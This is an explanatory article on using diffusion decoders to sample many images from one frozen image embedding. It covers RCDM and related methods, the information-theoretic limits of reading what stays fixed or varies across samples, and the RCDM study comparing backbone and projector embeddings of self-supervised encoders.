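# Diffusion decoders that sample many images from one frozen image embedding, and what the variation shows

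## How a diffusion decoder is trained on a frozen encoder

An image encoder is a neural network that maps a picture to an embedding, a vector of usually a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. Similar pictures tend to get similar embeddings, so a small program can use them to sort photographs, search a collection or help steer a robot without processing pixels. A diffusion decoder is a second network that works in the opposite direction. It takes an embedding and some random noise and turns the noise, step by step, into an image that fits the embedding. Different noise gives a different image, so researchers can generate many images from one embedding and compare them to work out what the embedding records about the original picture. The encoder is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while the decoder trains.

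### Encoders with no way back

Three encoders recur in this work: SimCLR, DINO and CLIP. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which learns without human labels (self-supervised learning). SimCLR makes two altered copies of each picture in a batch of N by cropping at random, distorting the colours and blurring. The loss falls when the two copies of one picture get similar vectors and rises when either comes close to the other 2(N − 1) copies in the batch, or 16,382 copies at the largest batch size of 8,192 pictures. The colour distortion matters more than one might guess, because crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution and a network could otherwise match them on colour alone.

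DINO (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021, *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*) trains two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher, on different crops of one picture, without comparing it with other pictures. The teacher gets only large crops, while the student also gets small ones. Training adjusts the student until its output matches the teacher's, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The networks could also match perfectly by giving the same output for every picture, so DINO shifts and sharpens the teacher's outputs to prevent this.

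*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the 2021 CLIP paper, describes training an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs, so that each image's vector ends up close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of other captions.

The autoencoder, an older design, includes a decoder because it trains an encoder and a decoder together to rebuild the input. *Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning* (2023) explains that contrastive methods, such as SimCLR and CLIP, replace the decoder with a small network called the projector, and the reconstruction loss with a loss on the similarity of vectors. Chen and colleagues avoided generating pixels because it takes a lot of computation and may not be necessary for learning a useful representation. DINO's loss also compares outputs with outputs, and none of the three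 methods requires an image to be recoverable from its embedding.

The projector sits on top of the main network, the backbone. In SimCLR, the backbone is a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, which outputs 2,048 numbers. The projector reduces these to 128, and the loss applies only to those 128 numbers. After training, researchers usually discard the projector and keep the backbone's output.

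Chen and colleagues suspected that the projector was losing information, so they trained small classifiers to identify, from either vector, which alteration a picture had undergone. For this test, they added rotations and noise to the alterations used in training. Classifiers identified which of four rotations had been applied with 67.6% accuracy from the backbone's output and 25.6% from the projector's, compared with 25% for guessing. They distinguished clean pictures from noisy ones with 99.5% and 59.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Both vectors had 2,048 entries in this test, so their size does not explain the gap. Greyscale was an exception, since it could still be identified from the projector's output with 97.4% accuracy, though guessing would score 80%. Anyone decoding "SimCLR's embedding" therefore has to specify which vector they mean.

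DINO offers a similar choice. Its usual backbone, a vision transformer, cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and produces one vector, called a patch token, for each of the 196 squares. It also produces a class token, which gathers information from the whole picture and serves as a pooled embedding. In the small version of the model, each token has 384 numbers, so the full set holds far more than the class token alone and should leave a decoder much less to fill in.

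Researchers want to know what these vectors contain because other systems depend on them. An encoder is usually tested by how well a classifier performs on its embeddings, but Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) argue in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* that a classification score gives a narrow view of what an embedding retains. The score covers only labeled attributes.

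A current example from robotics is *DINO-WAM* (Soleymanzadeh, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a compact robot controller that learns both to output movements and to predict the features that a frozen DINOv2 encoder (DINO's successor) will produce for upcoming camera frames. The controller computes movements without access to these predictions, and the deployed robot omits the prediction branch, so the DINOv2 features serve only as a training signal. With that signal, the success rate on real disassembly tasks was 79.2%, compared with 68.3% for a version trained on movements alone. If DINOv2's features omit some detail of a latch or a screw, the controller cannot learn it from this signal, and one cannot tell from the success rate which details are missing.

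### Adding noise and learning to predict it

The decoder of Bordes and colleagues is the Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Model, or RCDM. Its training repeats one small exercise a great many times. Take a training picture $x_0$ and compute its embedding $h = f(x_0)$ with the frozen encoder $f$. Pick a noise level $t$ at random, draw an array $\epsilon$ of Gaussian noise with the same shape as the picture, and mix the two:

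$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ sets the proportions. It lies near 1 at the lowest noise level, where $x_t$ is almost the clean picture, and near 0 at the highest, where $x_t$ is almost pure noise. Li, Katabi and He (2023), in *Self-conditioned Image Generation via Generating Representations*, write this mixture for noised embeddings, and it has the same form for noised images. The decoder network then receives $x_t$, $t$ and $h$ and has to output the noise that went in. In its standard form the loss is

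$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, f(x_0)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the decoder's weights, the only ones that training changes, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the decoder's estimate of the noise. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of squared differences over all pixels. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over training pictures, noise draws and noise levels. Most of RCDM's design comes from ADM, an earlier diffusion model by Dhariwal and Nichol. The released version uses 1,000 noise levels and also predicts a variance for each step, which adds a second term to the loss.

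At low noise, the image is still visible in $x_t$ and the embedding $h$ adds little. As the noise increases, the image almost disappears, and the network can lower its loss only by using $h$. If the embedding records a dog on grass, the network can subtract a plausible dog on grass from $x_t$ and predict the rest as noise.

Because the loss is a squared error, the best possible guess is an average. A guess at the noise is also a guess at the clean picture, since the mixing formula can run backwards:

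$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,h)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

For a perfectly trained network, $\hat{x}_0$ is the average of all pictures compatible with both $x_t$ and $h$. At the highest noise level, $x_t$ contains no information about the picture, so $\hat{x}_0$ is the average of all pictures with embedding $h$, which is blurry wherever those pictures differ.

This training is harder than ordinary conditional generation. Bordes and colleagues point out that a class label such as "goldfish" comes with hundreds of pictures, while a rich embedding usually comes with exactly one. Because the network almost never gets two different pictures with the same $h$, it has to use pictures with nearby embeddings to learn how pictures that share an embedding can vary.

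### Drawing many images from one embedding

Sampling starts from an array of pure noise, $x_T$, where $T$ is the highest noise level. The network guesses the noise, the formula above turns that guess into a rough clean picture $\hat{x}_0$, and the sampler mixes noise back in at a slightly lower level:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,h) + \sigma_t z$$

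In this rule, known as DDIM, $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of it is added. The loop runs until no noise remains. The first estimate of the picture is the blurry average. Each later step narrows the set of pictures compatible with $x_t$, so the estimate settles first on a layout and then on details. The network receives the same embedding $h$ at every step. Running the loop again with the same $h$ and a new $x_T$ produces another image. With a perfect network and small enough steps, the results would be draws from $p(x \mid h)$, the distribution of natural pictures whose embedding is $h$.

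If $\sigma_t$ is zero, sampling is deterministic, so one embedding yields different images only from different starting noise. If $\sigma_t$ is above zero, sampling is stochastic, and two runs from the same embedding and starting noise can produce different images. The parameter $\eta$ scales $\sigma_t$. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes unCLIP, a decoder for frozen CLIP embeddings. Its variations start from noise recovered from the original picture, so they differ from that picture only if $\eta$ is above zero.

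Many diffusion models also use guidance, a sampling setting that strengthens the pull of the condition. In the common version, classifier-free guidance, training blanks out the embedding some of the time (10% in unCLIP), so that the network also learns to predict noise without it. The sampler then computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

$$\epsilon_{\text{guided}} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,h) + \tau\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,h) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

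The symbol $\varnothing$ marks the blanked embedding, and $\tau$ is the guidance strength, with zero meaning no guidance. Li and colleagues apply the same formula to a generator that fills in masked image tokens. Guidance raised their Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the images with confidence, from 186.9 to 253.4. That score is computed over a whole collection of generated images, so it does not measure the spread among draws from one embedding, which guidance usually reduces as it makes images more realistic. An older version, classifier guidance, pushes each step along the gradient of a separately trained classifier. RCDM uses neither kind of guidance, which suits its purpose because guidance can make samples alike for reasons unrelated to the encoder.

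### Where the embedding enters the network

RCDM feeds the embedding in through its normalisation layers. Such a layer rescales each channel of the network's internal activations to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies by a gain and adds an offset. In conditional normalisation the gain and offset depend on the embedding:

$$a \;\mapsto\; \gamma(h)\,\frac{a-\mu}{s} + \beta(h)$$

Here $a$ is an activation, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and spread of its channel, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned functions of $h$. One layer first reduces $h$ from 2,048 numbers to 512, which go to every residual block of the decoder. The gain and offset are the same at every position in the image, so $h$ can scale and shift whole channels but cannot directly change one corner of the image alone.

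A simpler method is to use a linear layer to map $h$ to the same length as the vector that encodes the noise level $t$, then add the two. Bordes and colleagues compared this with conditional normalisation on DINO's backbone embeddings, at 128 by 128 pixels, and found no visible difference in the samples. This suggests that the choice of method does not drive their results, though the comparison covers only one encoder at a modest resolution.

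unCLIP adds the embedding to the timestep vector too, and also turns it into four extra tokens. These join the tokens of the text caption in a list that the decoder's attention layers can draw on. Cross-attention works with such a list: each position in the image forms a query, compares it with a key for every token, and takes a weighted mix of the tokens' contents. This suits patch tokens well, because a position at the lower left can draw mostly on patches from the lower left. With a single pooled vector there is nothing to choose between. The weight is always 1, and cross-attention amounts to adding the same vector everywhere.

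### Reading the samples

Bordes and colleagues sample repeatedly from one embedding to see "which aspects are common to all samples, thus identifying what is encoded"; they interpret the aspects that vary greatly as information the embedding did not retain. Ramesh and colleagues interpret image variations decoded from CLIP embeddings in much the same way. Comparing samples like this makes the decoder useful for studying encoders, and the approach is older than diffusion decoders.

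Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, reconstructed images from their representations without a decoder. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until the image's representation matched a target, with a penalty that favoured smooth images in a normal brightness range. Different starting noise gave different reconstructions, which they compared to find invariances, the changes to a picture that leave its representation the same. From the deepest layers of a classifier, the method reconstructed a flamingo as several flamingos at different positions and sizes. Its weakness was its reliance on the hand-written penalty. When they relaxed the penalty, the representations still matched very accurately, but the images barely resembled anything natural.

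Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a decoder with a squared error on pixels. It outputs the average of all natural images that could have produced the features, the same blur from which diffusion sampling starts, and they used the amount of blur as a measure of invariance. On the classifier AlexNet, their decoder recovered colours and rough positions from the top layers, where the gradient method had recovered neither, so conclusions about the same network could depend on the inversion method. The decoder also coloured grass and trees correctly from features computed on greyscale pictures. That colour came from the decoder's prior, meaning what it had learned about typical images, and is early evidence that a decoder's output can include content that is not in the features.

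A year later, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) removed much of the blur by adding a loss on image features and a second network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The decoder still produced one image per embedding. Such a sharp image is in some ways harder to interpret than a blurry one, because the uncertain parts look as crisp as the rest.

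Stochastic decoders show the uncertainty as variation among samples. In *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018) trained PixelCNN++, a model that generates an image one pixel at a time, to sample from $p(x \mid h)$ for each layer of small classifiers. On photographs of objects and house numbers, the samples varied more for deeper layers, as expected if each layer discards information. PixelCNN++ also assigns an exact probability to any image, which gives a lower bound on how much information a layer keeps. Diffusion decoders do not provide this bound as directly. The images were tiny, though, and Bordes and colleagues note that most work with PixelCNN++ stays at 32 by 32 pixels.

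Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, handled larger natural images in two stages. An autoencoder produces a fuller code for each picture, and an invertible network, which can run exactly in either direction, splits that code into the embedding under study and a remainder with a Gaussian distribution. Keeping the embedding fixed and resampling the remainder gives new pictures. A year before RCDM, they stated explicitly that preserved information stays constant across the samples and discarded information shows up as change.

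RCDM replaced the two stages with one network, trained end to end without labels, that produces images of 256 by 256 pixels. Bordes and colleagues describe its aim as producing natural images from the level set of $h$, which is all the images that the encoder maps to $h$. Gradient inversion moves noise towards the level set but tends to produce images that don't look natural, while an unconditional diffusion model produces natural images without using $h$. RCDM's loss only measures how well the network predicts noise, and training never passes a finished sample back through the encoder, so whether a sample lies in the level set has to be measured afterwards.

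## What follows when an attribute stays fixed or varies

The rule for reading samples is that an attribute that stays fixed is encoded and an attribute that varies is discarded. Both inferences depend on assumptions about the decoder and about how common the attribute is, and they fail in different ways. Researchers still apply the rule without qualification. *Missing Target-Relevant Information Prediction with World Model* (2025), for example, uses it to interpret RCDM samples. The paper presents PrediCIR, which searches for images using a picture and a text that asks for a change to it.

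### Encoding as a drop in uncertainty

Let $A$ be an attribute with a few possible values, such as sky colour, and to keep things simple let the sky be either blue or grey. An ideal decoder draws from $p(x \mid h)$, and labelling the sky in every draw gives $p(A \mid h)$, the chance of each colour given the embedding. Entropy measures how much uncertainty about $A$ remains:

$$H(A \mid h) = -\sum_a p(a \mid h)\,\log_2 p(a \mid h)$$

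This is 0 bits if every draw has the same colour, 1 bit if half are blue and half grey, and 0.47 bits if the split is 90/10. The information that $h$ carries about $A$ is the drop from the uncertainty that existed before anyone looked at $h$:

$$I(A;h) = H(A) - H(A \mid h)$$

Samples from one embedding only show the second term. The first, $H(A)$, depends on how common each colour is in the population of pictures being considered. Suppose an encoder records that a photo shows a beach but drops the colour of the sky, and 90% of beach photos have a blue sky. The samples will split 90/10 whichever population is considered. If the population is all outdoor photos and half of those have blue skies, $H(A)$ is 1 bit and the split corresponds to 0.53 bits of information about the sky. If the population is beach photos, $H(A)$ is already 0.47 bits and the split corresponds to no information about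 the sky.

Mutual information is an average over embeddings, and the same subtraction for a single embedding can mislead. If skies are 90% blue and 10% grey overall, but 10% blue and 90% grey in samples from one embedding, both entropies are 0.47 bits and the difference is zero, even though the embedding has reversed the odds. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) define the uncertainty left by each embedding and then average over all of them. A claim about an encoder therefore needs samples from many embeddings, because a figure made from one photo of a dog is evidence only about that photo.

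Visible variation among samples is also a poor guide to how many bits of information were lost. Nash and colleagues estimated how much information about the whole image survives in each layer of a small classifier. By far the biggest drop came between the first and second convolutional layers, but the biggest jump in visible variation came later. They suggest that people underestimate how much information is in fine pixel detail.

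### What a real decoder can establish

A trained decoder samples from some distribution $q(x \mid h)$ that only approximates $p(x \mid h)$. There is a fair way to score it on an attribute. For each of many held-out pictures, generate samples from its embedding, note what fraction have the sky colour of the original picture, and take the negative logarithm of that fraction. The average of these scores is the cross-entropy:

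$$H_q(A \mid h) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(A \mid h)\big] = H(A \mid h) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid h)\,\Vert\,q(A \mid h)\big)\big]$$

From here on $H(A \mid h)$ stands for the average over embeddings. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the penalty for using $q$'s probabilities in place of the true ones, and it is never negative. So the cross-entropy is at least $H(A \mid h)$, and

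$$H(A) - H_q(A \mid h) \;\le\; I(A;h)$$

Nash and colleagues derive this bound for whole images, and Pimentel and colleagues for single attributes. Apart from estimation error, a decoder scored this way can understate how much information the embedding contains about $A$ but can't overstate it.

The fixed-or-varying reading uses the entropy of $q$ itself, which measures how much the samples differ from one another, instead of the cross-entropy. The resulting estimate of the information in the embedding can be too high or too low. In the beach photos, the encoder drops the sky and the true split is 90/10, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Suppose the decoder exaggerates what is typical and draws a blue sky 99% of the time. The entropy of its samples is only 0.08 bits, so someone judging by the spread would conclude that the embedding holds 0.39 bits about the sky. The cross-entropy, which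 checks the samples against the original pictures, is 0.68 bits, because one beach in ten has a grey sky and the decoder gives that only a 1% probability. Subtracting 0.68 from 0.47 gives a negative bound, which correctly provides no evidence of any information.

Comparing two embeddings through two decoders can also mislead, because one bound may be tighter than the other. Pimentel and colleagues had this problem with BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. BERT's vector identifies the word, so it must hold at least as much information about the word's part of speech as the vector from fastText, an older method with one fixed vector per word. Yet they estimated that BERT held more in only five of eleven languages, and 0.13 bits less in Turkish. They attribute this to the difficulty of fitting the predictors on limited data. Comparisons between two image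 decoders trained on different embeddings could be wrong for the same reason.

### When an attribute varies

If some samples have blue skies and others grey, the embedding may not specify the sky's colour, or the decoder may have failed to use the colour information in the embedding. The second explanation is more likely for small objects, because learning how $h$ records the colour of a distant traffic light would barely reduce a loss summed over pixels.

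Yu, Zheng and Yu (2026) report an extreme case in *Do You Remember?*. They trained a diffusion decoder on the internal states of a language model that had processed pictures of faces, and it produced pure noise. In a control run, a decoder of the same design produced clear faces from the pictures' codes before the language model processed them. They conclude that the states contain approximately zero recoverable visual information. The control shows that the decoder design can produce faces, but the decoder's failure on the states doesn't show that the information is missing. They also report that the language model writes accurate skin analyses of these pictures, so some information about the faces must get through, though perhaps not in the layer they decoded.

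The word "discarded" raises a deeper difficulty. A digital picture is a finite grid of whole numbers and an embedding is a list of real numbers, so two different pictures will hardly ever produce exactly the same embedding. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) make this point for image patches in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*: with exact arithmetic, the code fully determines the patch, so $H(x \mid h)$ is zero and gives no information about the encoder. Pimentel and colleagues reach the same result for sentences. If "discarded" is taken literally, then, most level sets contain one picture, an ideal decoder would return the original every time, and the encoder has discarded nothing. Some operations do destroy information, such as the common activation function ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. But counting sky colour as encoded because it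 changes the ninth decimal place of an embedding does little to show what the encoder is useful for.

One remedy is to add a little noise to the embedding before asking what it holds, as Spiridonov and colleagues do in a test with tiny binary patches. Another is to limit who is doing the reading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from intercepted messages in cipher. In Shannon's theory the messages carry full information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation could break the code. For anyone with a normal computer they carry practically none. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors and define

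$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to A) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(A) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid h)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid h)$ is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ achieves when it receives $h$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(A)$ is the lowest without $h$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, their difference is ordinary mutual information. Enlarging $\mathcal{V}$ can lower the two entropies but cannot raise them.

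In Shannon's theory, processing a vector can never add information about $A$, so a projector's output holds at most as much as the backbone's output. Usable information, however, can grow with processing, just as deciphering a message makes its content available to readers who couldn't get at it before. An attribute can therefore vary in samples from a backbone and stay fixed in samples from its projector, which would look like a contradiction under Shannon's theory.

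For a diffusion decoder, $\mathcal{V}$ consists of whatever predictions its architecture can produce from an embedding. A varying attribute then means that this decoder, after this training, couldn't use the attribute. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict $A$ from $h$, belongs to a different and simpler family. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) shows that the limited capacity of linear probes keeps their estimates below the true mutual information, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that an embedding can hold a great deal of information about an attribute in a form so nonlinear that little of it is usable. So a linear probe and a decoder can each fail to use information that the other can use. If a probe predicts sky colour on new pictures clearly better than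 the base rate allows, the embedding holds some information about the sky, however much the samples vary. If the probe also fails, that strengthens the case that the information was discarded but doesn't prove it.

The right predictor family depends on the question. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the strongest predictor available because it gives the tightest bound, and that seems right for asking what information an encoder has discarded. A linear probe is more useful to someone who plans to put a linear classifier on top of the encoder.

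Spiridonov and colleagues trained linear decoders and progressively wider nonlinear ones to reconstruct the inputs to single layers of image classifiers. Where a layer actually compressed its input, wider decoders often recovered more, and recovery had levelled off by the widest size in only 44% of cases. Comparisons between layers were more stable, with the sign of the difference between a trained layer and a random one staying the same from the linear decoder to the widest in 18 of 20 cases. These decoders output a single reconstruction of a small patch, so the results apply only loosely to diffusion decoders, but they suggest that "encoder 1 keeps more of this than encoder 2" is a safer conclusion than "encoder 2 discards this".

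### When an attribute stays fixed

Some attributes are common enough to appear in every sample even if the embedding doesn't encode them. With the beach encoder that drops sky colour, a perfect decoder still produces ten blue skies out of ten 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} = 0.35$. In a real experiment by Yu and colleagues, the decoder drew blurred facial contours from the language model's states before the control run. The researchers warn that these contours may come from the decoder's learned prior rather than from information retained in the states. Their pictures were all of faces, so a decoder with no usable input would do best by drawing something like a face.

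Correlation between attributes is harder to deal with. Suppose an encoder records the type of vehicle in a picture but not its colour, that one vehicle in ten is a fire engine, and that 95% of fire engines and 10% of other vehicles are red. Vehicle type alone then gives 0.24 bits about redness. Mutual information correctly includes this, because the embedding does help to predict colour. But if the encoder is given a yellow fire engine, most samples will be red, and all of them will be red in 60% of sets of ten. People who say that an encoder "encodes colour" usually mean that it would record that this fire engine is yellow. That stronger claim is about $I(A;h \mid B)$, the information that $h$ adds about colour $A$ once the vehicle type $B$ is known, which is zero here.

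Guidance makes both errors worse. In an idealised case, it multiplies the odds of each attribute value by the embedding's evidence $\tau$ extra times. If an embedding tilts an even base rate to 60/40, the odds are 1.5 to 1. With $\tau = 3$ they become $1.5^4$, or about 5 to 1, so about five samples in six agree on an attribute that the embedding barely indicates. Premkumar (2026) shows the general effect in *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* using simple Gaussian data, where guidance increases the mutual information between samples and condition while distorting the distribution of the samples.

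An attribute's base rate is easy to estimate by generating samples from the embeddings of a few hundred unrelated pictures, or with the embedding blanked out if the decoder's training allowed for that, and counting how often the attribute appears. This also captures the decoder's own biases, such as producing blue skies more often than the training photos justify. It doesn't show whether a fire engine stays red across samples because the embedding encodes its color or because the decoder tends to make fire engines red. Testing that requires comparing samples from embeddings of different fire engines, including some yellow ones.

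The most direct way to test whether an embedding carries an attribute is to change that attribute in the input. Bordes and colleagues alter a test picture, for instance by zooming or removing the colour, then encode it and check whether the samples change accordingly. If a red fire engine is repainted yellow in the picture and the samples turn yellow too, the embedding must carry the colour, or at least some trace of the repainting, because the decoder received only the embedding. This is much better evidence than any number of red samples from a red engine. If the samples stay red, either the encoder or the decoder could have lost the colour.

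### How many samples it takes

Let $v$ be the chance that a single sample differs from the original picture in attribute $A$. All $n$ independent samples agree with the original with probability $(1-v)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $v$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$v_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Samples, all agreeing | 95% upper bound on $v$ |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 35% |
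| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

Bordes and colleagues show three, seven or nine samples per embedding in their main comparisons. An attribute that stays the same in all three samples could still change in most of the images the decoder would generate from that embedding, and one that stays the same in all nine could still change in more than a quarter of them. The bound also describes the decoder's distribution $q$, so the objections about base rates and correlation still apply.

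Searching samples for whatever they have in common also risks mistaking chance agreement for encoded information. An attribute with two equally likely values comes out the same in all of three samples a quarter of the time, so a reader should expect about five of twenty such attributes to look fixed even if none is encoded. Nine samples mostly remove this risk, because the chance that a given attribute matches in all of them is 1 in 256.

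Variation also has to be counted, because an attribute can be called "varying" whether it changes rarely or often. If one sample in nine has a grey sky, the 95% interval for $v$ runs from about 0.3% to 48%. At the low end the embedding almost settles the colour, and at the high end nearly half of samples would have a grey sky.

For a claim about an encoder, computing time is better spent on one sample from each of 300 embeddings than on 300 samples from one. Comparing each sample with its own original gives the same 1% bound, in this case on the average rate of change across pictures. It would be natural to also sample a few embeddings heavily, to see whether the average hides pictures that change at different rates.

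### Passing samples back through the encoder

The re-encoding check tests whether a generated picture $\hat{x}$ belongs to the level set by passing it through the frozen encoder and comparing $f(\hat{x})$ with $h$.

Suppose the encoder maps two generated pictures, one with a blue sky and one with a grey sky, to exactly $h$. Then $h$ doesn't determine sky colour. This holds even if the decoder is badly trained or heavily guided, because it depends only on how the encoder maps the two pictures. But the pictures may differ in other ways too, and the effect of a darker sky on the vector might cancel out that of a brighter sea. The result therefore proves that the encoder is invariant to the whole difference between the pictures, not necessarily to sky colour alone. For a claim about photographs, both pictures must also look natural, since an encoder can map images that resemble no photograph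 to the same vector.

If an attribute stays the same in every sample, that does not prove that the embedding determines it. Even if a thousand samples all show blue skies and encode to exactly $h$, there could be an image with a grey sky that has the same embedding but that the decoder never generates.

A sample's embedding almost never equals $h$ exactly, for the same reason that two pictures almost never share an embedding, so whether a sample matches depends on what counts as close. Bordes and colleagues compare a sample's distance from $h$ with the distances of random photos, photos of the same class, the nearest training photos and altered copies of the original. They also check whether the original is the sample's nearest neighbour among real pictures. In their examples, the samples are closer to $h$ than the nearest training photos are.

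Nash and colleagues made a similar comparison, with a less reassuring result. For the fully connected layer of their classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a random sample was on average 0.74 from the target, while the nearest training picture was 0.53 away. For the convolutional layers, the samples were closer than the nearest training picture. The fully connected layer's samples varied most and were also furthest from their target, so some of their variation may reflect the decoder's error.

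*Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025) reports that plausible images from a trained decoder of the RCDM type had embeddings far from the target. Its method builds the re-encoding check into the sampling. At each step, it encodes the current estimate of the clean image, measures the squared distance between that embedding and $h$, and adjusts the image to reduce the distance. It then keeps the closest image from the whole run. This is a good way to find pairs of images that prove an invariance. It is less suited to estimating $p(A \mid h)$, because searching for the closest match does not sample images in proportion to how common they are.

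Distance alone also doesn't show what has changed. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added random noise to the features of several networks and reconstructed pictures from the noisy features. In the lower and middle layers of the classifier VGG19, they still recovered the picture accurately after moving the features by a correlation distance of 0.7, where 0 means perfectly correlated and 1 means uncorrelated. They found similar patterns in the lower to middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP. This can happen because random noise spreads over all directions. Suppose an embedding of 2,048 numbers stores sky colour along one direction, with blue and grey one unit apart. Random noise with a total length of 10 moves the embedding by only about 0.2 along that direction, so the colour survives, whereas a change of length 1 from blue towards grey would alter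 it.

The distance used for comparison has to be specific to the attribute. For sky colour, it is how far the embedding moves when only the sky in a real picture is repainted. Suppose the generated pictures, when re-encoded, have embeddings within 0.3 of $h$. If repainting the sky moves the embedding by 0.05, a grey-skied sample at distance 0.3 is no evidence that the encoder dropped the colour, because that distance is six times the shift that the colour would cause. If repainting moves it by 2, a sample with the wrong sky should have landed far outside 0.3 unless some other difference made up for it. Blue skies in every sample would then reflect information in $h$ and not only the decoder's tendency to produce blue skies. Changing one attribute alone is easy for greyscale or overall brightness and much harder for the breed of a dog or the material of a table.

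## The RCDM study: backbone against projector embeddings

Bordes and colleagues first posted the RCDM study in December 2021 and revised it in August 2022. They compared six ResNet-50 encoders trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Five used self-supervised methods: SimCLR, DINO, Barlow Twins, VICReg and SwAV. Barlow Twins and VICReg match the vectors of two altered copies of a picture and penalise correlation between the vectors' entries. SwAV sorts pictures into clusters and trains the encoder to assign both copies to the same cluster. The sixth encoder, trained with supervision to predict the class labels, served as a comparison.

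A decoder works only with the kind of embedding it trained on, so each kind needed its own RCDM. Several of the self-supervised encoders therefore needed two decoders, one for the backbone's output and one for the projector's. Bordes and colleagues then encoded held-out pictures from ImageNet's validation set and drew seven or nine samples from each embedding.

### What stays and what varies

Samples from the backbone embeddings look much like each other and like the original. They keep much of the background and, if the picture shows an animal, even its pose and size. Samples from the projector embeddings vary far more. They keep the general subject but not its surroundings, and some show a different class of object. The supervised encoder falls in between. Its samples keep the subject but little of the background. Among the backbones, DINO's samples vary least, and those of SimCLR and VICReg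 vary more.

Bordes and colleagues concluded that invariance to crops and colour changes arises mostly in the projector, which users discard. Many people had assumed that the backbone itself was invariant, because the self-supervised training loss rewards this invariance.

The direction of this difference is expected, since a projector's output cannot hold more information than the backbone's. The samples also show which attributes start to vary, and roughly how much.

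Linear probes also show that information is lost in the projector. Across four self-supervised methods, a linear classifier identified the ImageNet class 7.9 to 10.1 percentage points less accurately from the projector's output than from the backbone's. For Barlow Twins, accuracy fell from 72.6% to 62.9%. Bordes and colleagues also decoded the validation pictures that a probe classified with the most and the least confidence. In the most confident group, every sample belonged to the same class as the original, while in the least confident group, the samples of a picture varied in class. So variation in the samples tracks uncertainty about the class, at least at the two extremes.

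Barlow Twins fits this agreement less well. In their appendix, Bordes and colleagues note little difference between the samples from its backbone and those from its projector, except that the projector's samples respond less to a change of colour. Yet its probe gap of 9.7 points is as large as the others. A gap of this size can therefore occur with either a large or a small difference in samples, so it supports the main finding less strongly than it first appears to.

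One possible explanation is that the Barlow Twins projector keeps the information but rearranges it into a form that a decoder can use but a linear classifier cannot. Another is that its output is larger, with 8,192 numbers compared with 256 for DINO's, and a larger vector can hold more detail. The study did not vary size separately. Size can't be the only explanation in general, because Chen and colleagues found large losses in SimCLR's projector when the backbone and projector vectors both had 2,048 entries.

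### Changing the picture and decoding again

In the second test, Bordes and colleagues shifted a picture vertically, zoomed in or out, and removed or distorted its colour, to see whether the samples would change in the same way. The main comparison covers the backbones of DINO, SimCLR and the supervised encoder, with three samples per condition.

Samples from all three backbones followed the zoom, the change to greyscale and the background colours, but not the vertical shift. The projectors' samples still followed the zoom but appeared to ignore greyscale and background colour. The methods differed here too, with DINO's projector responding to hardly anything except scale and SimCLR's keeping some information about the background.

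Three samples are enough for some of these conclusions. If a decoder normally produces a greyscale picture 2% of the time, three greyscale samples in a row would happen by chance about once in 125,000 tries. If they appear as soon as the input loses its colour, the embedding almost certainly encodes that change. This is good evidence against the belief that the backbones are invariant to the alterations used in training.

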